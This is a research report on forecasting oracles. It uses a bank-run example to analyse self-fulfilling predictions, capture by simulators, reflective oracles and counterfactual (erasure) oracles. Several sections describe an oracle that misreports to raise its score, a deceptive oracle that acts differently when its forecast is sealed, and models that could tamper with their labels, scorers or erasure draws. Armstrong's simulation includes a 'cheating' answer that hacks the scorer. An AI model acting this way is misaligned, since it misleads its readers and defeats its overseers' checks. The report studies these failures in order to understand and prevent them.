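The oracle scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. Announcing 100% instead of the accurate forecast of 90% raises the chance of a run from 90% to 94.6%. The forecast then overstates the danger by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers the score by about 0.006. But the outcome is also more predictable, which raises the part of the score that depends on predictability from 0.820 to 0.898.

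The newspaper's track record would not look alarming. When it predicts a run on a bank, one follows about 95% of the time, even though the bank had only a 10% chance of a run before the newspaper published its prediction.

The same effect appears in a milder form at the low end of the table. Reporting 3% scores better than reporting the accurate 10%, because the reassuring headline keeps some depositors at home and makes a quiet week slightly more predictable.

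Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast made with certainty gets an infinite penalty if it is wrong, so the oracle won't announce that a run is certain. But its highest-scoring forecast is still about 97%, and a run then happens about 94% of the time. Switching to this rule therefore reduces the exaggeration but leaves a run almost as likely.

These numbers depend on an invented curve. Under the quadratic rule, announcing that a run is certain scores better than reporting a 3% chance only if the announcement raises the true chance above about 92%. If depositors were slightly calmer, the oracle would have no reason to make that announcement.

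### How often the accurate forecast loses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the bank's problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule. For every such rule and every fixed point short of certainty, there is a response function that has only that fixed point, yet under which a different forecast has a higher expected score. The response function can even be one that always dampens the forecast's influence, as Banach's theorem requires.

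A trader who already holds many contracts that pay out if the bank fails may overpay for a few more if the purchase frightens depositors. The trader loses a little on the new contracts, but the old ones gain value. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading such contracts at set prices, so an oracle near its fixed point has the same reason to push its forecast a bit further.

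A bank with calmer depositors shows how this works with one fixed point. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast adds only a quarter of a point to the chance of a run, and the only accurate forecast is 20%. Then $f(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p$. The accurate forecast scores 0.68 under the quadratic rule, but the highest-scoring forecast is 5%, which scores 0.7025. Publishing 5% instead of 20% lowers the true chance of a run to 16.25%, but understates that chance by 11.25 points.

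The size of the error follows a simple pattern. Setting the derivative of the expected quadratic score to zero gives

$$f(p) - p = f'(p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right),$$

where $f'(p)$ is the slope of the response function. The error equals the slope times the distance between the forecast and 50%. For the calmer bank that is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, as it should be. An optimal forecast between 0% and 100% can therefore be accurate only if the response function is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%.

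Both are coincidences, and Oesterheld and colleagues generalise this observation in a theorem. They assume that the scoring rule is smooth and that the response function is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, one that doesn't favour any exact combination of value and slope. With probability one, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is then both performatively optimal and a fixed point. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of certainty, which can be optimal and accurate if readers always make them come true. It also doesn't establish how large the error is, which could be as small as the sixth decimal place.

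For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the error can't exceed half the steepest slope of the response function. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by a tenth of a point, the oracle could misreport by up to five points. In simulations with straight-line response functions, the worst errors matched this limit for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes, the worst errors were smaller because readers made almost any forecast come true.

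Oesterheld and colleagues also tried questions with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random response functions and searched for the best-scoring forecast for each, abandoning the 52 searches that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948 cases, the best forecast was on average 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences, so moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1. Half of the forecasts were within 0.076 of the true probabilities, but a quarter were more than 0.138 away.

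Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, though the correlation was only 0.31. The position of the fixed point had a stronger but less reliable effect. These are toy worlds, and the random functions weren't modelled on how people respond to forecasts. Still, the results suggest that the bank example isn't a rare exception. Some specially designed scoring rules can make the error small for questions with two outcomes, but not for questions with more.

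### Influence, reward and harm

The bank example combines influence over the outcome, a reward for using that influence, and a bad result. People often discuss these as one problem, but any of them can be missing.

People often make forecasts to influence the outcome. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, observe that we usually want predictions of high risk to be self-defeating and predictions of low risk to come true. For example, a hospital that learns a patient is likely to die should treat the patient to try to prevent the death.

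Rewarding an oracle for influence doesn't have to lead to a bad result either. At the calmer bank, the oracle's misleading forecast deprives depositors of an honest warning, but it also prevents some runs, which makes the bank less likely to fail.

The harmful result can also occur when nobody rewards the forecaster for influence. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. It was right about the past, because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care. If doctors used the ratings to decide whom to admit, they would send these patients home, and more of them would die. A forecaster who wanted to stay accurate could try a middling risk score, which would lead to middling care and middling results. The score would then be accurate, making it a fixed point, but these patients would be worse off than under the old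 policy.

Accuracy after publication is a weak test of whether a forecast did any good. Harel says that self-fulfilling reactions pose no special problem for prediction because they can only help it succeed, which is true if success means matching the outcome. Zezulka and Genin reply, in effect, that this makes such reactions more dangerous than self-defeating ones. People at least learn that something is wrong when a forecast fails, but after one succeeds they may conclude that nothing could have been done.

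Researchers disagree about what the forecaster should aim for instead. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every reasonable test of calibration and still have the largest squared error of any available forecasts when each is judged on the outcomes it produces. The bank's 60% forecast comes close to this, since it is perfectly calibrated but scores near the bottom. Perdomo therefore treats the score that includes the forecast's own effect as the true measure of performance, while Oesterheld and colleagues see that same score as the source of the incentive to mislead. On Perdomo's measure, the bank's best forecast is that a run is certain, which is a good reason not to make predictive accuracy the only goal. Perdomo does allow for goals that favour good outcomes directly.

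Choosing forecasts for their good effects can stop working once readers notice. Zezulka and Genin imagine officials who adjust unemployment risk scores so that caseworkers will offer training to more women. The caseworkers eventually notice the change, stop trusting the scores and use them differently. In the bank example, readers who suspect that a forecast is meant to steer them may likewise respond to it differently, and the oracle would then be using the wrong $f$.

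### An oracle that doesn't know it is an oracle

An oracle could cause self-fulfilling prophecies without understanding that its answers affect the world. People have explored this possibility through the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that predicts whatever its users ask about. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes several ways such a machine could reach a fixed point, a prediction that is accurate given that it has been announced, without modelling itself.

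The simplest is repeated use. The operators ask the same question again and again, and each time the oracle takes into account that people have read its last answer. For the original bank, applying $f$ to each forecast gives the next one. Forecasts that start at 55% fall towards 10%, while those that start at 65% rise towards 90%. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on whether the first forecast was above or below 60%, even though the oracle reports its honest estimate at every step and gains nothing from the bank's collapse.

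Two machines can also produce self-fulfilling predictions together. Neither needs information about itself, as long as each receives the other's predictions and forecasts how people will react to them.

A machine might also assume that another predictor is always right. Suppose the machine forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. If an important person in the story is about to consult the other predictor, a draft where that predictor is wrong seems implausible, so the machine changes what the predictor says. The person then acts differently, which changes the rest of the story. The revisions can stop when the prediction and its consequences agree. The post's author later conceded that this isn't certain to happen, because fixing one part of a story can spoil another. But a consistent story would be among the most plausible, so a good search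 would tend to find one.

Although a machine doesn't have its answer while it is still working it out, it may be able to guess the answer and take it into account if it has answered enough similar questions before. It may not need to guess. If someone regularly asks the machine what they will do next, and often follows the prediction when they can see how, their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, and the predictions that work best as suggestions persist. The two settle into a fixed point, where the prediction stays accurate after the person hears it, without either of them looking for one.

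## Tests that tell the two failures apart

When the newspaper prints a high forecast and a queue then forms outside the bank, we can't tell from the queue alone whether the forecast went wrong, or how. Simulator hypotheses may have inflated the forecast, or depositors may have reacted to it. The bank may also have been in trouble anyway, in which case nothing was wrong with the forecast. Three tests help to separate these explanations: hiding the forecast, correcting the oracle's beliefs, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

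### Hide it, correct it, or wait

In the sealing test, the editor locks the forecast in a drawer until the week is over. If the forecast is still wrong, readers' reactions can't be the cause. Capture still causes an error under these conditions, because simulator hypotheses with a three-bit lead produce a forecast of 81%, against a true chance of 10%, whether or not a depositor sees the number. Sealing does prevent self-fulfilment, so an oracle with accurate beliefs, asked about a week in which nobody reads its answer, correctly reports 10%.

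The oracle has to know that the answer will stay hidden. Suppose it expects its forecast to be printed and honestly reports a 90% chance of a run, which is a fixed point because printing that number would make the chance 90%. If the editor then changes his mind and locks the forecast away, the chance is only 10%. The forecast looks badly wrong, but only because the editor asked about a week in which it would be printed and checked the answer against a week in which it wasn't.

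The true-belief test replaces the oracle's beliefs with accurate ones, including an accurate response function, and leaves everything else unchanged. This removes capture, which consists of distorted beliefs. The performative problem remains, because an oracle that knows exactly how depositors will react still gets its highest quadratic score by announcing that a run is certain. Nobody can carry out this test on a working oracle, because anyone who had the true beliefs wouldn't need the oracle. The test is still usable in theoretical analysis and in toy worlds whose designers set the chance of a run.

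The outcome test only requires waiting to see whether the predicted bank run happens. A self-fulfilling forecast will probably come true, while a captured one will probably fail if it stays sealed, because simulators in another universe can't influence depositors in this one.

Here are the four combinations for the bank, using the same response function as before:

| | Sealed forecast | Printed forecast |
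|---|---|---|
| **True beliefs** | Forecast 10%, chance of a run 10% | Forecast 90%, chance of a run 90% |
| **Captured beliefs** | Forecast 81%, chance of a run 10% | Forecast 81%, chance of a run 83% |

The top right cell shows the bad fixed point, but an oracle with true beliefs could also have printed 10%. The bottom row assumes that the captured oracle prints the same number it would have put in a sealed forecast. In the left column, capture changes the forecast but doesn't affect the bank. In the top row, publication changes what happens to the bank.

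The bottom right cell shows that the outcome test can miss a captured forecast, because the forecast can come true once people read it. The test can also wrongly suggest capture. If the regulator responds to a forecast of 30% by guaranteeing deposits, printing that number cuts the chance of a run to 5%. Weeks without a run then count against the forecast, even though no simulator influenced it. Outcomes are therefore much more informative about sealed forecasts than about printed ones.

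Even with sealed forecasts, the evidence may be weak. Suppose an auditor somehow has the true program and compares its record with the captured oracle's. The evidence favours the true program by 4.7 to 1 after one calm day and by almost 9 to 1 after three. The ratio can never exceed 9 to 1, because the true program started with a ninth of the oracle's weight.

The tests also can't distinguish capture from ignorance. An oracle that knows nothing about banks might forecast 81% too. Its error would remain if the forecast were sealed and disappear if the oracle's beliefs were true, as an error caused by capture would. To identify capture, someone would have to look inside the oracle and find which hypotheses produced the forecast.

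### An allowance for error

A theorem of Ray Solomonoff's explains how an oracle can be captured and still have an excellent record. Let $\mu$ be the process that really generates the data, as a sequence of zeros and ones, and assume that some program can compute its probabilities. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program, and let $M$ be the forecast made with the universal prior. At step $n$, take the difference between the probabilities that $M$ and $\mu$ give to the next bit being zero, square it, and average over all the histories that $\mu$ might have produced. If $S_n$ is the result, then, in the form given in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*,

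$$\sum_{n} S_n \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The bound follows from the guarantee about logarithmic scores, which limits the total loss to $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural logarithms. The expected logarithmic loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, so the squared differences add up to at most $\frac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$.

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the oracle has a lifetime allowance of about 347. A forecast of 81% when the truth is 10% uses up 0.51. The allowance would cover nearly 700 such forecasts, but this is only an upper limit and doesn't show that simulators could cause that many. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* gives a more general version of the limit that also covers the oracle with only two programs left. That oracle's allowance is $\tfrac12\ln 9$, or about 1.10, and it uses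 almost half of that on the first day.

The theorem's limit on total error, like the limit on logarithmic scores, allows a large, isolated error to arrive late, which is the kind of error capture requires. Solomonoff infers that the individual errors must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of bits so far. That would follow if the errors shrank steadily, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they do.

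A companion theorem in *Minimum Description Length Induction* shows that, with probability one, the oracle's forecasts converge to the true ones. Errors as large as the captured forecast's must therefore stop eventually. However, the theorem gives no time limit, and the bank may no longer exist by then.

An oracle can also make new errors when the subject changes. Solomonoff imagines a system that has become very good at answering questions about algebra and is then suddenly asked about linguistics. A process that can answer both kinds of question takes longer to describe, so $K(\mu)$ is larger and so is the allowance for error. An oracle that has spent ten years forecasting floods could therefore be badly wrong in its first forecast about a bank, even if no simulators had influenced it.

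Real oracles may not have even this much protection, because they can only approximate the universal prior, and Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations don't always converge. People often defend the prior's dependence on an arbitrary choice of machine by saying that different choices converge with enough data, and its uncomputability by saying that it can be approximated. Neth argues that they can't rely on both defenses at once.

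### When the forecast becomes an input

The convergence theorem assumes that $\mu$ generates the next outcome from the past data alone. This holds only while the forecast is hidden, so the original theorem doesn't cover published forecasts.

*Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* outlines how to extend Solomonoff's theory to systems that act. In it, Hutter writes, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." He starts with a system that chooses outputs and receives losses but doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcomes. The best policy overall is then to make the best choice at each step. When outputs do affect outcomes, Hutter makes the probability of each new observation depend on past observations and all outputs so far. He says convergence can be proved for these distributions in much the same way.

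For the newspaper, this means treating the printed forecast as part of the question and the outcome as the answer. Solomonoff's paper shows that the total expected squared error in learning from such question-answer pairs is less than $k\ln 2$, where $k$ is the number of bits needed to describe how the answers depend on the questions. An oracle that makes enough printed forecasts can therefore learn the response function $f$.

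The oracle learns the effects of only the forecasts it publishes. An oracle that has published 10% every week for years may know precisely how depositors react to a 10% headline but have no data on a 90% headline. Its estimate of the rest of $f$ then comes from its prior and whatever it knows about people.

Even an oracle that knows the whole of $f$ must still choose what to print. Three oracles could learn the same response function equally well and print 10%, 90% and 100%. The first two forecasts are accurate, while the third is performatively optimal under the quadratic rule. More data about depositors would not settle which oracle is behaving correctly, because none is mistaken about depositors. Hutter treats the choice as a separate problem in which the system minimises its total expected loss, planning ahead where necessary. That gives a definite answer, but for a newspaper oracle scored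 on accuracy, printing that answer causes the bank to fail.

The newspaper's oracle can therefore have a capture problem even when every assumption of the convergence theorem holds, because the resulting errors stay within the limit the theorem allows. Performativity breaks one of the assumptions. Repairing that assumption restores the learning guarantee but doesn't determine which forecast the oracle will make.

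### Programs that consult the same oracle

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a formal treatment of predictions that depend on one another. Its "oracle", a term from computability theory, is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. Given a program $M$ that always prints 0 or 1, and a threshold $p$, the device answers 1 if $M$ prints 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random. A device that meets these conditions for every such program is a reflective oracle.

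A program can query the device about itself. Suppose a program queries whether it will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints the opposite of the answer. If the device always answered 1, the program would always print 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would also be wrong. But if the device answers 1 exactly half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, so no arrangement of programs can produce a contradiction.

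The bank with the deposit guarantee works the same way. The regulator asks the device whether the chance of a run exceeds 30%, and guarantees deposits if the answer is 1. If the device answers 1 with probability $\tfrac27$, the 5% chance of a run with the guarantee and the 40% chance without it average out to

$$\tfrac27\times 5\% + \tfrac57\times 40\% = 30\%,$$

which is exactly the threshold, so the device may randomise. No single published number could be accurate for this bank, but a reflective oracle can handle it because the regulator learns only the random answer.

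Knowing that a reflective oracle exists doesn't tell us what it will answer. Suppose there are two depositors, and each wants to withdraw if the other does and to stay if the other stays. Both staying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Both withdrawing is another. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, there is a reflective oracle under which the players play it. The bank therefore survives under one reflective oracle and fails under another. Both oracles satisfy the definition, so the theory leaves open the same choice between fixed points that the newspaper's oracle has to make.

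Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). This means that a program can keep revising its answers until they settle on the right ones, though there may be no way to tell when they have settled. But the paper questions whether anything could justify the assumption that every player consults the same reflective oracle. If two newspapers bought their forecasting systems from different companies, for example, there would be no obvious reason for the systems to reach the same fixed point.

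### An oracle nobody ever reads

The sealing test could not tell the two failures apart if the newspaper locked away every forecast forever, because capture would disappear along with self-fulfilment. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, simulators distort forecasts to change how people act, so they would gain nothing by distorting a forecast that nobody will ever read.

The editor can therefore detect capture only by sealing some of the oracle's answers while people read the others. The simulators also mustn't be able to tell which answers he will seal. If they could, they would forecast accurately on those questions and give their false forecast on one whose answer will be published, so the captured oracle would pass the test.

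Reading fewer answers might weaken capture without removing it. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the simulators choose their targets at random, but favour predictors whose output they would gain more by corrupting. Suppose they have the three-bit lead when people read every forecast, and the newspaper then starts printing only one in a hundred, chosen unpredictably. Their expected gain falls by a factor of 100. If their effort falls in proportion, their odds drop from 8 to 1 to 0.08 to 1, and the captured forecast drops from 81% to 16%. This result depends entirely on how the simulators divide their effort, and with a large enough lead, they would still have the better odds after the same cut.

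### A hostile author in the real future

Some dangerous forecasts don't fit either description. Suppose the editor asks the oracle for the text of the banking supervisor's next spring report instead of for probabilities. Suppose also that a hostile AI system will control what the supervisor publishes by then. An accurate oracle will reproduce the hostile system's text, so the newspaper will receive a document designed to manipulate whoever reads it, months before the hostile system writes it.

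Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, calls a closely related problem "Reward Takeover on Real Earth". In this scenario, a hostile AI system or an unfriendly government gains control of the data used to train or score the oracle. The oracle foresees this and gives answers that suit the hostile party. Dai lists this problem separately from simulators who interfere with the training signal.

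*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why people might run into such an author by accident. It considers large language models that predict what would follow a user's text in the real world. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Asking for unusually good work of any kind may likewise lead the model to predict what an AI system would produce. If someone asks for a complete solution to the problem of AI safety, dated a year from now, the most likely source may be a deceptive AI system trying to gain people's trust.

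This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't very capable and its training data contains no text by a hostile AI system. The predictor only has to account for the possibility that such systems could exist and predict what they might try to write. Hubinger and colleagues give a small example in which GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, continued an essay on the future of AI and ended it by attributing the article to "an AI writer". They acknowledge that the model's later training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI system, so the example is weak evidence about how it identifies authors, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

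The hostile system publishes the same supervisor's report whether or not the newspaper reads a prediction of it, so the response function can be perfectly flat. The report still looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy on the three tests: the sealed forecast is accurate, correcting the oracle's beliefs doesn't help, and the outcome confirms the prediction. Better beliefs may even make matters worse, since the oracle would reproduce the manipulative text more faithfully. Sealing the forecast protects the readers but doesn't change the event, whereas sealing a self-fulfilling forecast would have prevented it.

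The hostile author really exists in the oracle's future and the true hypothesis includes it, so this isn't capture either. The motive is similar, though, because an AI system that expects people in the past to have consulted predictors has a reason to write for those readers, much as simulators do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about periods or situations in which powerful AI systems are unlikely to exist. That would make a hostile author less likely, but it wouldn't help with capture, because simulators could reproduce the same period.

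They also notice that predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AI systems are unlikely to arise, but dangerous if such systems are likely. Predictors used this way therefore help least in the futures where people most need help, unless someone finds a way to steer the predictor towards human authors.

### Two newspapers

The sealing test can miss a self-fulfilling prophecy when there is more than one oracle. Suppose a second newspaper in town has its own oracle. The first newspaper seals its oracle's forecast, but the second prints a forecast of 90%, and its readers raise the chance of a bank run to 90%. The first oracle, which took its rival into account, also forecast 90%. Its sealed forecast is accurate even though it had no effect on anyone.

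Yet each oracle can help create the pattern that the other learns. In a simple version, one newspaper prints its forecast while the other seals one, and they swap roles each week. Depositors respond to the printed number according to the usual response function. The sealed oracle works out the true chance of a run, scores well, and prints that number the following week. From 65%, the printed forecasts reach about 83% after ten weeks and keep climbing towards 90%, as they do when people question a single oracle repeatedly. This happens even though both oracles are honest and are scored only on forecasts that nobody read.

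The true-belief test shows that something is wrong, since both oracles already have true beliefs and the bank is still in danger. The outcome test gives the same result as it does for ordinary self-fulfilment. Only the sealing test fails, because it hides one forecast at a time and so detects no influence from either oracle, even though the two together have plenty.

Sealing both forecasts in the same week would expose the problem. If each newspaper independently seals its forecast one week in ten, both are sealed together one week in a hundred. With ten newspapers, all ten would be sealed together one week in ten billion. The newspapers could raise this to one week in ten by sharing a random draw, but rivals may not want to cooperate, and may not know about all the other oracles.

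A shared draw wouldn't stop another predictor from guessing the sealed answer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a predictor will model the sealed oracle, assume that people will read its answer, and base its own forecast on what that answer would have been. The sealed answer then affects the outcome through the other predictor's guess about it. Two oracles with similar training might not even need to model each other in detail, because each could treat its own answer as good evidence about the other's. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it probably isn't enough for a predictor to ignore its own direct effects, and that people should ask it about worlds without any powerful AI systems. That condition is hard to meet when the question is about what will happen to a bank next week.

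### An oracle with its own goals

Training may also produce a model that doesn't aim for accurate forecasts, or aims for them in the wrong way. Hubinger and colleagues call one such possibility a deceptive agent pretending to be a predictor. Suppose the newspaper's oracle correctly estimates that the chance of a run is 10% without a forecast, but has the goal of making the bank fail. It can print 90%, which becomes accurate once people read it and scores as well as the harmless 10%. Neither the outcome nor the score distinguishes this oracle from an honest one that happened to settle on the upper fixed point.

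This oracle's behaviour on the sealing test depends on whether it can tell that the forecast will stay sealed. If it can, it reports 10% in the drawer and 90% in the newspaper, which looks like a performative problem. If it can't, it reports 90% either way, and the sealed forecasts are badly wrong, which looks like capture. The true-belief test then rules out capture, because capture disappears when an oracle's beliefs are correct and this oracle's beliefs already were.

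An oracle that aims to harm the bank isn't simply a performative problem, because its aim doesn't come from the effect of publication. If the newspaper stopped printing forecasts, this oracle might look for another way to harm the bank, whereas one that aims only for a good score on this week's question would have nothing further to gain.

It is unclear how easily training would produce such goals, and much depends on the training method. In the discussion under Dai's post, one participant imagined a procedure that scrambles a model whenever it fails at a task and leaves it unchanged whenever it succeeds. A model lasts only if it keeps succeeding, so the procedure favours models that make their own future tasks easier. Such a forecaster could gain from ruining the bank now, since a closed bank can't have a run and every later forecast about it would get a perfect score.

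Christiano replied that most methods in use don't work like that, because they improve performance on each task separately. The participant agreed that the argument didn't apply to gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the current data. Another participant thought that a model which cares about later tasks might still emerge, because it is easier for training to find. Dai doubted this for an oracle trained only to predict, because training would tend to remove any concern for later tasks that made the current forecast worse. But caring about later tasks doesn't lower the score on the current one when the harmful forecast scores as well as the harmless one.

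## Erasure: scoring answers that nobody reads

If nobody ever reads the forecasts, the oracle has no reward for influencing the bank, but the newspaper has nothing to print. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by using a random draw to decide whether people read an answer. The oracle writes its answer before anyone knows the result of the draw, and it earns points only if nobody reads the answer. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, because its answer describes a world in which nobody saw that answer.

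The draw works well against self-fulfilling forecasts. It leaves capture in place, though, and in some cases makes it worse.

### How the draw works

Suppose the newspaper's oracle answers a thousand questions a day about banks, floods and elections, and the editor sets the chance of erasure at one in a thousand. He asks whether a certain bank will suffer a run this week. The oracle writes down a probability, and a random number generator then determines whether that answer is erased.

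Nearly always, the editor shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then prints the forecast. One time in a thousand, the generator triggers an erasure, and the forecast goes to an automatic scorer and no person ever sees it. When the week is over, the scorer checks a source the editor named in advance to see whether there was a run, and awards points under a proper scoring rule.

In symbols, let $I_E$ be 1 if the erasure $E$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for a forecast $p$ when outcome $i$ occurs is

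$$R = I_E\, S(p,i).$$

Only the chance of a run given an erasure affects the expected reward. In principle that chance could depend on the forecast, but after an erasure no depositor has read it, so

$$P(\text{run}\mid E, p) = P(\text{run}\mid E) = q_E$$

for every $p$. If erasures have probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward under the quadratic rule is

$$\varepsilon\left[\,1 - 2q_E(1-q_E) - 2(p-q_E)^2\,\right].$$

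This is the expected score of the forecast in the drawer, multiplied by $\varepsilon$. The oracle can't change $q_E$, so its best report is $p = q_E$, which is 10% for our bank. When the newspaper printed and scored every forecast, forecasting that a run was certain had the highest expected score, 0.892. Under an erasure, the same forecast has an expected score of −0.80, while the honest forecast of 10% has 0.82.

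Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a much more dangerous oracle than one that nudges depositors. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. The draw makes such an answer worthless to the oracle, because people read an answer only after the oracle has received its zero, and nobody reads an erased answer.

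The oracle must have no influence over the draw that decides whether its forecast is erased. Under the quadratic rule, an honest 10% forecast scores 0.82 on average if erased and 0 if printed, so an oracle that could affect the generator would gain by causing more erasures. Under the logarithmic rule, the same forecast scores −0.33 on average if erased, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures.

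The scorer must also be able to look up the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and records the result. The editor must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle and printing its answer, because the first oracle could then be forecasting a world that the second had influenced. But he can put many questions into one draw and add up the scores.

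### Training examples chosen at random

Dai points out that a counterfactual oracle does supervised learning on randomly selected questions. In supervised learning, a system produces an answer, the training procedure compares it with a correct answer, called a label, and the system adjusts. An erasure means that the random draw has picked this question as a training example, and the label is what happened at the bank.

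Dai's version adds two requirements. The oracle's answer must not influence the process that produces the label, which rules out self-fulfilling labels. The oracle must also keep learning while in use, so that it can adjust when the world changes. Dai warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly while it adjusts.

Christiano had described nearly the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which people label a random subset of cases after the system has dealt with them. If the system can't predict which cases will be selected, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on the first should carry over. He thought the full procedure would usually be overkill, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure generator to pick their training examples. *Human in counterfactual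 loop* applies the idea to systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Each time such a system acts, there is a very small probability that it consults a person. Otherwise, it does what it thinks the person would have said.

Learning only from erased answers is slow. If one answer in a thousand is erased, the newspaper's oracle gets about one training example a day. A natural approach would be to train it on old data first, then use erasures to keep it up to date.

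In a comment on Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the label is a record in a physical machine, not an abstract truth, so a capable enough oracle might alter it. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't train a model to do this, so the problem was what kind of model the training happens to produce. A model that tries to match the label behaves just like one that tries to get a good score, until there is a chance to tamper with the scorer.

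Dai at first thought that a label-matching model would settle the objection, then noticed that it could also succeed by changing the label. The newspaper would need a model that tries to match the record while ignoring any power it has to change it. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was no longer sure that training could reliably produce it. Any trained oracle has this problem, but here it makes the equation $P(\text{run}\mid E,p) = P(\text{run}\mid E)$ partly a claim about security, not just about who reads the newspaper.

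### Forecasts about a world without readers

The drawback of this design is that the newspaper prints how likely a run would have been if the forecast had stayed hidden, while most readers want to know how likely a run is now that the forecast has been published.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the difference in a small experiment. They invented 26 companies whose profits were 25, 24 and so on down to zero if nobody saw a forecast. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network predicted each company's profit and learned only from erased answers.

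The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed accurate after publication. Once the network is fully trained, every company's profit is 1.3 times its published forecast. The average squared error on published forecasts is then about 19, even though the network correctly predicts what profits would be without a published forecast.

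Erasure doesn't make the forecast for our bank any less accurate, because 10% is a fixed point and the chance of a run is 10% whether everybody or nobody reads the forecast. At the bank with the deposit guarantee, the regulator steps in whenever the published forecast reaches 30%, so no published number can be accurate. If he does nothing when no forecast is published, the chance of a run after an erasure is 40%, so the counterfactual oracle reports 40%. When the newspaper prints that forecast, the regulator guarantees deposits and the chance falls to 5%. The forecast is badly wrong as a prediction, but it was useful because it warned the regulator.

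Readers have to understand what the number measures. Someone who mistakes the 40% for the current risk will withdraw money from a bank that the guarantee has just made safe.

An erased week may also differ from a week in which the newspaper never had an oracle. Some depositors who are used to a forecast on page three may wonder why the space is blank. The oracle's answer then describes how depositors behave when they see the blank, rather than how they would behave if the newspaper had never had an oracle. This doesn't bring back the incentive to mislead, since the blank looks the same whatever the oracle wrote.

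### Four oracles and one curve

In 2019 Armstrong simulated four designs on the same problem. Each oracle had to forecast a number between −5 and 5, and the average outcome depended on the forecast. At two fixed points, −2 and 4, the average outcome equaled the forecast. Outcomes varied much more at 4 (standard deviation 4) than at −2 (standard deviation 1), so a forecast of 4 was far less useful. He also put a "cheating" answer in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent an output that earns a perfect score by hacking the scorer or tricking a person.

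The "deluded" oracle didn't model its own influence. It started with a random guess and then forecast the average of the outcomes it had seen. Out of 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, 69.3% ended at the bad fixed point of 4. The other 30.7% drifted down to −5 and stuck there, because the simulation allowed nothing lower. These shares are roughly what the curve implies, since forecasts above −2 tend to move up towards 4, forecasts below it tend to move down, and 30% of the possible starting points lie below −2. In both groups, the oracle's error was larger after it had settled than while it was learning.

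The low-bandwidth oracle could choose only among the 11 whole numbers. It spent 1,000 turns trying them all, then stuck with whichever had the smallest average error. Because −2 and −3 have the same expected error, it settled on −2 in about half of the runs and −3 in the rest. The high-bandwidth oracle used the same method with steps of 0.1, which gave it 101 options. These included the cheating answer, 2.5, which it stuck with after trying them all.

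The counterfactual oracle used the deluded oracle's averaging method, but only on the 10% of turns that ended in an erasure. In the simulation, an erasure had the same effect on the world as a forecast of 0, and outcomes then averaged 1. The oracle's forecast quickly converged to 1, the correct value. The cheating answer gave it no advantage, because that answer only works if someone reads it.

| Design | Forecast it settled on | Average squared error if people read the forecast |
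|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 4 (69.3% of runs) or −5 (30.7%) | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 (50.3%) or −3 (49.7%) | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 |

The last figure was calculated for this report from Armstrong's curve. Publishing a forecast of 1 moves the average outcome to 2, so anyone who checthe published forecasts against outcomes will see the counterfactual oracle as worse than the low-bandwidth one, and much worse than the cheat.

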